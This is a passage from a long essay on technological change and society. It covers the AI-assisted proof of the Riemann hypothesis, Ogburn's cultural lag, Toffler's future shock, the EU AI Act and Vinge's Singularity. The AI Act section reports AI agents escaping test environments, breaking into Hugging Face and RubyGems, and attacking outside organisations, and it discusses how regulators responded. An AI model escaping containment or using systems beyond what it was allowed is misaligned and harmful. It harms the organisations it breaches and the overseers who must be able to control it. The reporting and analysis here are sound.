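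ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If true, this would limit the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes. The estimate gives about 78,628 primes below one million. There are 78,498, so the error is 130. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number below which primes are counted, which is 1,000 for one million.

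In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself, though Anthropic's model Claude had made a major advance on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from earlier ones.

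A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had accepted the reasoning. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, as he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

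Understanding the proof has taken longer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof's length at 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. Alpöge had said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts could not understand his outline of the main ideas. By 25 November, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the code in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a much shorter derivation, but it lacked one necessary bound.

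The proof took mathematics past a point where human mathematicians had got stuck. It is less clear whether this required a greater-than-human intelligence. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The proof also builds on a great deal of existing human mathematics, and 167 years without a proof do not show that people could never have found one. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported that Alessandro Maria Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, had released a separate proof on the same day, made without AI. Mathematicians, some using AI, found problems in it that he would have to resolve. If he succeeds, his proof will show that a person could solve this problem without AI, though other problems might still require it.

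Stent also worried that mathematics would become too abstract for anyone to care about. That had not happened two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. They might be less eager to hear about the hundredth proof that they cannot read. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have only begun to learn why, so the proof is a small example of abundance that they have not yet absorbed.

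The proof provides little evidence about the will to make progress, because Claude was helping Alpöge, a very ambitious person who had planned since his student days to work on the problem. If machines start choosing and solving problems without such a person, research will no longer depend on how secure people felt as children. Machines could then replace the minority that keeps Stent's society running, and discoveries could continue even if everyone else had lost interest in them.

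## Ogburn and Toffler: institutions and people that adjust too slowly

Stent worried about people who withdraw because change is too fast for them. Nearly fifty years earlier, the American sociologist William Ogburn had described a similar problem in laws and institutions. In *Social Change* (1922), he separated a society's material culture, such as its machines and factories, from its "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and institutions people use to live with them. When material culture changes, adaptive culture usually has to change too, but it tends to do so later. Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag" and thought many social problems build up during it.

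One of Ogburn's examples was forestry. Early American settlers had more trees than they needed and too little farmland, so it made sense to cut and burn the forests. By the late nineteenth century the forests around the Great Lakes were disappearing, but a serious conservation movement began only in about 1904. Ogburn put this lag at 25 years or more.

### Fifty years of industrial accidents

Ogburn's most detailed example was the injured worker. When people worked with simple tools, serious accidents were rare, and someone hurt through an employer's negligence could sue. Railways and powered machines made accidents common. But in an English case of 1837 and an American one of 1841, judges began to develop new defences for employers. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless himself, or had been hurt through a fellow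 worker's carelessness.

There were no early accident statistics, so Ogburn estimated the number of deaths. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. If men had died at work at the same rate as around 1913, one per thousand each year, 3,500 would have died in 1870 and about 300,000 over the next forty years. Few of the injured got much from the courts. In a New York study of 902 temporary injuries, 397 workers received nothing from their employers, and another 304 recovered less than half of what the injury had cost them.

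Workers' compensation laws replaced these lawsuits with fixed payments for each kind of injury. Germany had such a law in 1884. Maryland passed a limited one in 1902 and Montana in 1909, but courts struck both down. Five states had laws in force by the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 42 of the 48 by the end of 1921. Ogburn thought the United States had needed these laws since some time between 1850 and 1870 and had broadly adjusted by 1915, a lag of about half a century.

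Americans could have copied Germany, so a lack of ideas does not explain the delay. Ogburn pointed out that most state legislatures met only every two years, and that the people who need a reform are often a minority of those who must agree to it. He thought the laws would have come sooner if everyone had worked at dangerous machines.

He also believed that the laws prevented accidents, because employers who have to pay for injuries try to avoid them. In one group of steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. But it had been falling since 1907, before any state had a working law, so something else must have contributed.

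### Is "lag" the right word?

The word "lag" suggests that technology leads and that culture ought to follow. Ogburn accepted that culture can also lead, as when a religion determines what people build. He claimed only that most changes in his own time began with inventions, and pointed out that nobody had adopted steam power to suit a new kind of family. That is a fair defence of his account of history, but it does not show that culture ought to do the adjusting.

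"Lag" also describes Ogburn's own example poorly. American law responded quickly to the new machines, since judges were already protecting employers from injured workers' claims when the country had only about 3,000 miles of railway. It took much longer to respond in the workers' favour. In *A Prelude to the Welfare State* (2000), the economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found that many employers came to support compensation laws once lawsuits had become more expensive and less predictable. Much of the "lag" was therefore a conflict of interests, which ended when employers, the stronger side, also had something to gain.

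Measuring a lag is difficult too, because someone has to decide when the adjustment became due. The lag in American compensation laws was 65 years if they were due in 1850, but 31 if they were due when Germany showed that they could work. Ogburn admitted that for some of his other examples, such as legislatures and foreign relations, the degree of adjustment was often a matter of opinion. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, argues that it stayed popular despite such criticism because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Ogburn's own defense was that a lag with uncertain dates is still real. This is convincing for the accidents, since hundreds of thousands of men were hurt without adequate compensation whichever date we choose.

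It is less convincing for the Hopi of Arizona, whose villages stood on steep mesas that were easy to defend. Ogburn noted that nobody had attacked them for fifty years, yet women still carried water up the cliffs every day, and he suggested that living on the mesas had outlived its purpose. A century later, people still live in some of those villages. They may value a home and its ceremonies more than a shorter walk, in which case staying was a choice rather than a lag. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the people burdened by an old arrangement want to keep it, which injured workers plainly did not.

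Even a society that wants to adjust to new technology may never finish adjusting. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a profile of the sociologist, explains that when technology keeps changing, new lags appear as old ones are eliminated.

### Toffler's three pressures

Ogburn also asked whether human beings were suited to modern life, because their biology had probably changed little since the last ice age. He called this the theory of the cave man in the modern city and was cautious about it. He argued that culture can also adjust to people, and that an office worker who no longer hunts can exercise in a gymnasium. In a review also titled *Social Change* (1924), the psychologist Floyd Allport praised him for separating acts that something outside us provokes, such as flight, from those with an internal cause. People do not suffer from never fleeing if they never meet a danger such as a bear.

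Alvin Toffler was much less cautious in *Future Shock* (1970). A former journalist, he worked on the book with his wife, Heidi. He divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes, about 650 of them spent in caves, and thought that most of the goods in daily use had appeared within the 800th. He argued that the "human organism" can absorb only so much change and that the limits are "discoverable" (quoted in APF Compass, *Future Shock Revisited*, 2015). Beyond those limits, he argued, people suffer "future shock", with symptoms that range from anxiety and apathy to physical illness and violence.

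Toffler described three sources of pressure. Transience means that people's relationships with possessions, homes, friends and employers end sooner. Novelty means that people face more unfamiliar situations, in which their habits are no help. Diversity means that they have more options, which Toffler thought could turn into "overchoice". His example was the Ford Mustang, which buyers could order with many combinations of engine, body and extras. Just ten yes-or-no options would allow 1,024 different cars.

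The pressures multiply one another. Suppose people change jobs twice as often, each change involves twice as many options, and the share of new jobs that are unfamiliar doubles. They would then have eight times as many unfamiliar options to consider. Toffler argued that each surprise also tenses the muscles and raises hormone levels, and that the body wears out if this happens too often.

### The sailors' illnesses

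Toffler relied on the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe for evidence that change makes people ill. In 1967 they published a scale of 43 life events, based on ratings by 394 people of how much readjustment each event requires. The death of a spouse scores 100 points, marriage 50 and a change in eating habits 15. A person's score is the total for a period such as a year. Happy events count too, because Holmes and Rahe theorized that any change demands adjustment, which suited Toffler's argument.

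Rahe and two colleagues then tested the scale on more than 2,500 men aboard three American warships. The men reported their recent life changes before a cruise of six to eight months, and the researchers used medical records to count their illnesses at sea. Because the men reported the changes before the cruise, a later illness could not distort their memory of those changes. Toffler reported that the 10% of men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the least.

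The correlation between life changes and illness was only 0.118, so differences in life changes accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in illness. This is compatible with the seemingly large effect above. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the tenths of sailors with the most and fewest life changes would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart in life changes but only 0.4 apart in illness. A navy might notice that difference between large groups of men, but it could hardly use the scale to predict which sailor would fall ill.

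People still make much stronger claims about the scale. *Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a 50% chance of a stress-related problem for scores of 150 to 300 and an 80% chance above 300. The sailors' results don't support risks that rise so steeply. *Psychological Stress and Anxiety in Autoimmune Diseases*, which uses the same scale, warns against treating a score as the cause of one person's illness.

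*The social readjustment rating scale*, a 2023 paper proposing an updated version, calls the original well validated and counts more than 6,000 publications citing it, but also mentions repeated revisions to address doubts about its validity and reliability. One problem is that some items, such as a change in sleeping habits, may be early symptoms of an illness. In a 1976 review in Science, Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening found that correlations between life events and illness were typically below 0.30, which leaves at least 91% of the variation unexplained.

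The most damaging result for Toffler's argument came from Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer, who found in 1975 that undesirable events were related to distress and desirable ones were not. If so, the harm comes from misfortune rather than from change itself. Later research supports a link between stress and illness. In 1991 Sheldon Cohen and his colleagues gave 394 volunteers nasal drops containing cold viruses, and about 27% of the least stressed and 47% of the most stressed developed colds. But their measure of stress combined bad events with negative feelings, so the study did not test whether pleasant or neutral changes make people ill.

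The scale also has little to do with technology. Most of the events that score highest, such as deaths in the family, have always been part of human life. A villager in 1700 who had lost a wife and two children would have had a very high score without encountering any new technology. The data on the sailors therefore could not show that faster technological change raises people's scores, which is the evidence Toffler needed.

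### How people coped

The critic Ted Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, reports that Toffler's book sold at least six million copies, and argues that the exact opposite of its forecast happened. In a Time profile reprinted in Gizmodo's *The Disease of the Future (1970)*, Toffler called the neurosis and violence of 1970 "merely a foretaste" of far worse to come. American murder rates rose until about 1980, but they fell by about half between the early 1990s and 2014, while the internet and mobile phones were changing daily life.

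Some of the pressures also eased. About one in five Americans moved house each year in the 1960s, compared with fewer than one in ten in the early 2020s. Others doubted from the start that technology was to blame. A 1971 essay called *Future Shock*, from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues that technology changed daily life faster between 1890 and 1920 than in the thirty years before 1971. It attributes much of the stress of the time to rapid social, political and ideological change.

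The futurist writing in APF Compass thought that people had proved more adaptable than Toffler expected, but that one could make a compelling case either way. Defenders of Toffler can point to the rise in depression among American teenagers after about 2010, though researchers disagree about how much smartphones contributed. They can also argue that people coped with the changes of the last fifty years because they came slowly enough. There could still be a limit to how fast a change people can absorb, but Toffler never said where it was, so we can't infer from his failed forecast how close we are to it.

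### Too early to know, too late to change

Later writers on law and policy shared Ogburn's worry about timing but did not rely on a theory of the human organism. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University in England, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, for instance, a British royal commission on the motor car treated road dust as a major problem. Nobody foresaw traffic jams or suburbs that people can reach only by car.

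Acting early on every technology can cost more than waiting. Suppose one new technology in a hundred turns out to be harmful, and fixing a technology costs £1 million at the start or £50 million later. Fixing all hundred at the start costs £100 million, while waiting and fixing only the harmful one costs £50 million. Acting early on all of them is better if the late fix costs £200 million, or if the harm done in the meantime is great enough. Collingridge did not expect forecasts to become good enough to identify the harmful technologies early. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can detect quickly and correct cheaply.

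In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant and his co-editors called the legal version of this lag the "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Marchant thought this happened because many laws assume that technology will stay as it is, and because legislatures, agencies and courts were getting slower. An American privacy law of 1986, for example, gave weaker protection to emails stored for more than 180 days, at a time when storage was expensive and few people kept old messages. Once people began to keep their old emails online, the rule left years of private messages with the weaker protection.

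Marchant's second reason goes further than von Neumann's point about fixed human reaction times, because an institution can become slower than the people in it. Slow institutions are also easier to fix. Legislators can put expiry dates in laws, or let an agency update technical rules without a new vote. However, an agency that can change rules quickly is harder for voters to control and may be easier for companies to influence.

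### The AI Act and the agents that got out

The European Union's AI Act shows how these problems combine. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and it became law in August 2024. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Meanwhile, by METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year.

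AI agents broke out of test environments before that year ended. In May 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

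The AI Office then moved fairly quickly. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

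Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it contains two exemptions for research. One exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the other, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". The breaches happened during tests, so a company can argue that the Act did not yet apply.

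The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that companies must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Suppose a company tests a model in January, the model breaks into a hospital's computers, and the company starts selling it in June. On the Commission's reading, the company already had duties in January, while on the companies' best reading, the January test was exempt and the duties began later. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about the May incident, and the Act could have required that report only if at least some duties apply to tests.

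A model that the company never sells is a harder case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still be covered, and notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Matteo Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that a company can put an AI system "into service" by using it internally, unless the sole purpose is scientific research. An assistant that writes code for a firm's engineers could then fall under the Act even if no customer saw it. But the definition refers to a company's "own use in the Union", which may not include a system that employees use only in California.

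The Act's exemption for testing also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents reached the real world, but the companies had meant to test them in simulations. A regulator could argue that the conditions were real whatever the company intended. A company could reply that the phrase covers planned trials, such as trying out a medical program in a hospital, not accidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing, because lawmakers built the Act around products entering a market.

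Winning that argument might not achieve much. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but that does little about a model that was never on the market there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that companies can also say they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its safety problems are solved. The office has limited staff for this. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people there work on AI safety.

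Even if the exemption does cover the tests, it would be an awkward example of cultural lag, because lawmakers chose it deliberately when a failed test seemed unlikely to harm anyone outside the laboratory. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, which explains the exemption, says that the law should respect the freedom of science and support innovation. Collingridge's dilemma fits better, because lawmakers could easily have worded the exemption differently but did not know they needed to. Recital 25 also requires researchers to obey other EU laws, so the exemption does not protect a company from data protection rules, for example.

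The response was also much faster than in Ogburn's case. Americans waited about half a century for compensation laws, while the Commission was preparing formal proceedings within five months of the July breach. At METR's rate, the tasks that AI could complete became about 2.6 times longer in those five months. If the courts decide that the exemption covers the tests, the European Parliament and the member states could amend it, but they took more than three years to agree on the original Act and bring it into force.

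## Vinge in 1993: superhuman minds, or riches never absorbed

Ogburn and Toffler assumed that people would go on making the inventions that other people had to adjust to. Vernor Vinge thought this would soon end. He came to the subject through science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a short piece he wrote for the magazine Omni in January 1983 his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". SF Dictionary's *Singularity* quotes the passage in which Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, compared the result to the centre of a black hole, and said that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible.

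Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge turned this writer's problem into a forecast. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and smarter than any person. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that we could call the combination superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

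Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 76%. But they are not independent, because the first three need better hardware and, as Vinge added in his notes to a 2003 version, the biological route indirectly does too. If hardware stalled, all four would be set back at once.

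Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge gave calendar years and said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range was reasonable.

The 2030 limit depends on a guess about how much computing a brain does, as well as on the hardware trend. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where experts disagreed widely about this. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually assume, which could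 make the gap as large as ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a gap of 1,000 would close by about 2007 and a gap of ten billion by about 2042. Vinge also expected the software to be difficult, so he thought machines would probably need much more computing power than a brain before they became intelligent.

### Faster than natural selection

Vinge argues by analogy that the change would be sudden. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation by whether the animals that carry it survive. People can imagine what would happen and drop a bad idea without acting on it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could simulate outcomes even faster would outpace us as we outpaced the animals. They might also build more intelligent machines, as Good had argued.

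This works best where the simulation is accurate. A chess program can test millions of moves without touching a board because it has the complete rules. Nobody has complete rules for the human liver, so even a very fast mind would have to wait for some experiments. The analogy still holds, since human imagination is also inaccurate and was good enough to solve problems faster than evolution does. But progress might become extremely fast in some fields and only a little faster in others.

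Vinge also concluded that people could not foresee what superhuman minds would do. Science fiction writers, he said, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the real strangeness to come from minds of a different kind, which might copy and merge parts of themselves. He called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and argued that a dog's mind, even running very fast for a thousand years, would probably never reach a human insight. In a 1995 interview with Wired, which Elon University records, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable".

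### Competition and shared intelligence

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Even if every government feared it, work towards it would continue, because each advance in automation would bring such economic, military or artistic advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also doubted that people could safely confine superhuman minds or control them with built-in rules.

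The argument about competition is strong against a ban by one country, but weaker against an agreement among all the countries that could build such a machine, because "someone else" would then have to work in secret. Secrecy is easier with a few computers than with a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Von Neumann had also underestimated how long imperfect restrictions on weapons could last. Vinge himself left some room for choice, comparing people to someone who starts an avalanche and cannot stop it but may influence where it begins.

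Vinge hoped that people could influence the singularity through "intelligence amplification", in which computers make people more capable. He thought this was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included portable access to networks, better tools for working in groups, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers.

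Such a partnership once worked well in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters in an online tournament. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, so it may belong to the earlier stage, when a human partner still adds a lot. Amplification therefore lets people take part in superhuman work, but perhaps only for a while.

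Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be clearly safer than AI, but he was disappointed. Amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and people have evolved competitive instincts that a machine might lack.

### Two endings, both credited to Stent

Vinge discussed the alternative in a single parenthesis. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, adding that without it we would get a glut of riches that would never be absorbed. He referred readers to Stent's book but did not explain who would fail to absorb the riches or why.

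Later in the essay, he described a different outcome, citing Stent. If brains were far more powerful than most experts thought, or if machines could not think at all, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever develop a mind. The period would seem like a golden age, though progress would have ended.

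In a glut, technology improves faster than people can learn to use it, whereas in a stall it stops improving and people have time to catch up. In the earlier example, the available technology doubles every 10 years and the absorbed part every 20, so after 40 years society has absorbed a quarter of what is available. If progress stopped then, society would absorb the rest in another 40 years. Riches can remain unabsorbed for good only if ordinary progress continues or people stop trying to absorb them.

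Stent had predicted that people would stop trying, because security weakens ambition. When hardware progress stalls in Vinge's scenario, engineers still want better computers but cannot design them. People may also be eager to use the glut of technical riches he describes but unable to keep up with it. This difference matters because a superhuman designer could restart hardware progress without restoring anyone's ambition.

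In 1998 Vinge linked Stent to another future, suggested by the novelist David Brin, in which people return to a more traditional society that discourages risky exploration. This is closer to Stent's theory because the obstacle to progress is again what people want. But Brin's society would restrain ambitious people, while Stent's would produce fewer of them. Vinge seems to have used Stent's name for almost any future in which progress ends without a catastrophe. In a later version of the 1993 essay, Vinge dropped the reference after the parenthesis and kept only the one about stalled hardware.

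He also never explained how superhuman minds would prevent a glut. Perhaps they would use the riches themselves, but then ordinary people could be as bewildered as before. If people became superhuman through amplification, they might absorb the riches because they had changed. Or machines might help unchanged people adjust, but those machines would have to be good at teaching, organising and settling disputes as well as inventing.

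### Machines that are superhuman in some fields only

Vinge's contrast works best if a machine is either superhuman in general or not superhuman at all. AI systems in 2026 are neither. They helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but did not design any test that METR's staff considered useful.

A machine that is superhuman only at producing things can make a glut worse. Suppose a program finds 1,000 faults a week in the world's software, and the people who maintain that software can repair 100. The backlog grows by 900 a week, to almost 47,000 in a year. Each new machine skill would move the delay to the next task that machines do badly. If another program wrote the repairs, for example, someone would still have to check and install them.

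Superhuman minds and unabsorbed riches could therefore arrive together. The glut would shrink as machines learned to do more of the work of absorbing technology, but only where people let them. However much better than a judge a machine became at deciding lawsuits, people might still insist on a human judge because they want to hold someone responsible.

### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson wanted more careful criticism of Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good and Stent (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, but Good and Stent were not among them. Vinge replied, and a two-week open email discussion followed.

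Several critics objected to the word "unknowable". The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction does not have to be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would win, but people could reasonably think it very likely. The laws of physics would also limit superhuman minds, so we can already rule out some futures. Nick Bostrom added that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we could not tell which actions would help.

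Hanson attacked the comparison between people and goldfish. A goldfish does not understand us because it cannot understand anything abstract. People understand abstract ideas, so they could probably grasp the general nature of a much more capable mind if someone explained it to them.

Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He also described a superhuman that we could imagine fairly easily, with a conscious mind not much deeper than ours but extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, mostly accepted the milder wording. It is easier to defend, but it no longer implies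 that forecasting becomes impossible, only that it may become less reliable.

The critics also doubted that change would be sudden. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Hanson argued that problems get harder as the easy improvements run out. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law. He also distinguished a single gain from faster growth. A firm that halves the time it spends on calculations may raise its output once, but it will not necessarily grow faster every year afterwards.

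Vinge still thought that machines able to run simulations faster than brains could make the change look almost vertical to us. In the email discussion, he ranked a very fast transition as the most likely outcome. His second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. He hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer. Hanson concluded by complaining that Vinge's concept meant little more than big changes after superhumans arrive, and that Vinge would not defend his views on timing. This seems mostly fair. Vinge had improved his claim about prediction, but he had mainly repeated his analogy about speed.

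Hanson (1998) thought ordinary economics could describe explosive growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he proposed that the world economy has two modes. In the slow mode, growth depends on the return people demand before they will save instead of spend. In the fast mode, investment pays so well that only the world's total wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a switch in about a century and a half. Hanson could therefore agree with Vinge that dramatic change was possible but expect it more than a century later.

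In an exchange with Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney imagined ideas coming out of laboratories far faster than society could adopt them, with some people racing ahead while others held back. Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked like this, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. If Hanson is right, Vinge's glut is an extreme version of what normally happens.

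Vinge's reply to Sandberg is hard to reconcile with a glut of technology that society cannot absorb. He expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, even where they had invested heavily in old ones. But he also expected some people to be left behind, perhaps "city block by city block", with acute social strains.

### Vinge's signs in late 2026

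One sign Vinge named of the approaching Singularity was that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from firms not hiring people rather than from layoffs, and the report named AI only as a possible cause.

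That caution is reasonable because the fall began a few months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do little office work unaided. Interest rates had also just risen sharply, and many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic.

The size of the gap also depends on which trend researchers choose. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the 1.9% yearly growth of a group of white-collar industries between 2015 and 2019, and found a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, or 8%. With a trend of 1.3% a year since 2019, the same employment figures would give a shortfall of about 1.5 million.

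The pattern fits Vinge's prediction that automation would move up to higher-level jobs. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, reports another Burning Glass analysis that found the unemployment gap between workers with and without degrees had shrunk. But in 1998 Vinge set a stricter test, which was persistent technological unemployment and "not just job slots moving to new sectors". The American figures do not meet that test, because 4.4 million new jobs appeared elsewhere in the economy.

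Another sign was that ideas would spread faster. Vinge thought that radical ideas had once taken decades to become familiar and now took about eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination. Nobody has a good measure of this. He also expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace as it approached, but that idea is a counterexample to faster spread, since the heads of large companies were announcing that the Singularity had begun by 2026, 43 years after his article in Omni.

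Vinge also expected the decisive event to surprise the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only adjusted some settings. Researchers have had surprises, such as the sudden bend in OpenAI's loss figures and the agents that broke out of tests. But most recent progress has followed years of published measurements, and Pachocki has named the loss at which he expects the next transformative abilities. Nothing has yet resembled a machine that wakes up without warning. Such a surprise would not be much use as a warning sign, because people could observe it only after the event.

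Vinge made his best prediction in 1998, when he proposed watching how programmers build large systems. He would bet against a Singularity if they kept writing exact instructions, but thought one was probably coming if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. In that case, people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. In 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and training soon replaced hand-written rules across much of AI. Vinge was right about the change in method, although these networks resemble brains only loosely.

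### The 2030 limit

Vinge died in March 2024, with six years of his range left. Forecasters still disagree about whether superhuman AI will arrive within it.

The AI Futures Project thinks it probably will. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately make progress much slower. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace those researchers would arrive before 2029.

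The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. Both dates would be later if the estimates allowed for it taking longer.

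The different milestones explain only part of the gap. One occupation where AI lags can delay a milestone that requires it to be better in "every" one, while a milestone of "virtually all" tasks allows exceptions. But the institute's standard is lower in one respect, since a 90th-percentile professional is easier to beat than a top expert. It would be odd if AI passed the best experts at nearly everything in 2027 and then took another twenty years to pass good professionals at the rest.

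Timing also explains some of it. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's autumn measurements and the publication of OpenAI's loss figures. The AI Futures Project had this newer evidence, and it shortened its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. As the research equation showed, such a speed-up does not mean that the loop will sustain itself. The newer evidence makes the panel's dates look too late, but it gives better support for rapid progress than for a particular year.

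Vinge's forecast may be difficult to score in 2030. A machine that was better than people at research but worse at managing a school would be superhuman only by some standards. Vinge gave exact years to prevent people from moving the deadline, but they could still argue about whether such a machine fulfilled the forecast.

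## Vinge's scenarios without a Singularity, 2003 to 2007

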